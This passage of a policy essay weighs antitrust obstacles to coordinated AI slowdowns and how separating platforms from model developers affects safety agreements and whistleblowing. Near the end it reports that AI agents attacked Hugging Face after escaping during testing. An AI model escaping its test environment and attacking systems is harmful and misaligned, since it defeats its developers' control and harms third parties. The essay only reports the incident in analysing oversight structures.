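In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that price competition would endanger the public. One expert thought this decision might prevent courts from weighing the safety benefits of an AI slowdown against the loss of competition. If so, developers could lose an antitrust case over a joint pause even if they proved that the pause had made everyone safer.

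Guidance from the antitrust agencies tells companies what the agencies intend to do, and judges may find it persuasive, but subscribers could still sue for triple damages. An exemption from Congress would give more protection, but it could also shelter a cartel, and it would be harder to withdraw than guidance would be to revise. Guidance is probably enough for sharing information about flaws and accidents. For a slowdown, a law that set the pace for every developer would be safer than guidance or an exemption, because the developers would not need to agree on anything.

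Ferguson's worry about moats is more serious when a developer also owns a platform. aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it. Google could go further by helping write an industry standard and then requiring it for certification on Android. A rival that failed the standard would lose access to the most sensitive functions of Android phones as well as its reputation for safety. Standards written by a body that includes small developers and independent testers would reduce this risk.

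### Fewer parties to agree, or more parties able to refuse

Concentrated ownership makes some agreements easier to reach and keep. If three companies each own a platform and a developer, three chief executives can agree to keep a dangerous type of image tool off all their services. After separation, six would have to agree. If each had a 90% chance of keeping the agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all kept it would fall from 73% to 53%.

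An agreement to train models more slowly would still need only the three developers, but independent platforms might undermine it by switching to a developer outside it. Google had less reason to switch when it delayed Gemini 4 Argon because it had its own older models. The disadvantage of concentrated ownership is that one person can also break the agreement at both stages. If Musk changed his mind about slowing down, Grok's developer could release a new model and X could carry it the same day.

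An independent platform could refuse a model whose developer had skipped the promised tests, and it could tell a regulator why. At an integrated company, an employee would have to report the problem and might lose their job. But a platform that depends on one supplier, or has signed a strict confidentiality clause, may also keep quiet. A separation law could make such confidentiality clauses unenforceable against safety reports. Each platform would still have to decide on its own whether to refuse a model, because competing platforms that agreed to boycott a developer could face an antitrust suit.

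These advantages matter more for harm that happens after a model's release than for harm during testing. The Grok images caused harm after release, so X could have prevented most of it by refusing the tool, without an agreement among developers. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, before any platform had a model to review. An independent platform's veto comes too late to prevent accidents like that, so it matters more whether developers slow down, either together or because a law requires it.
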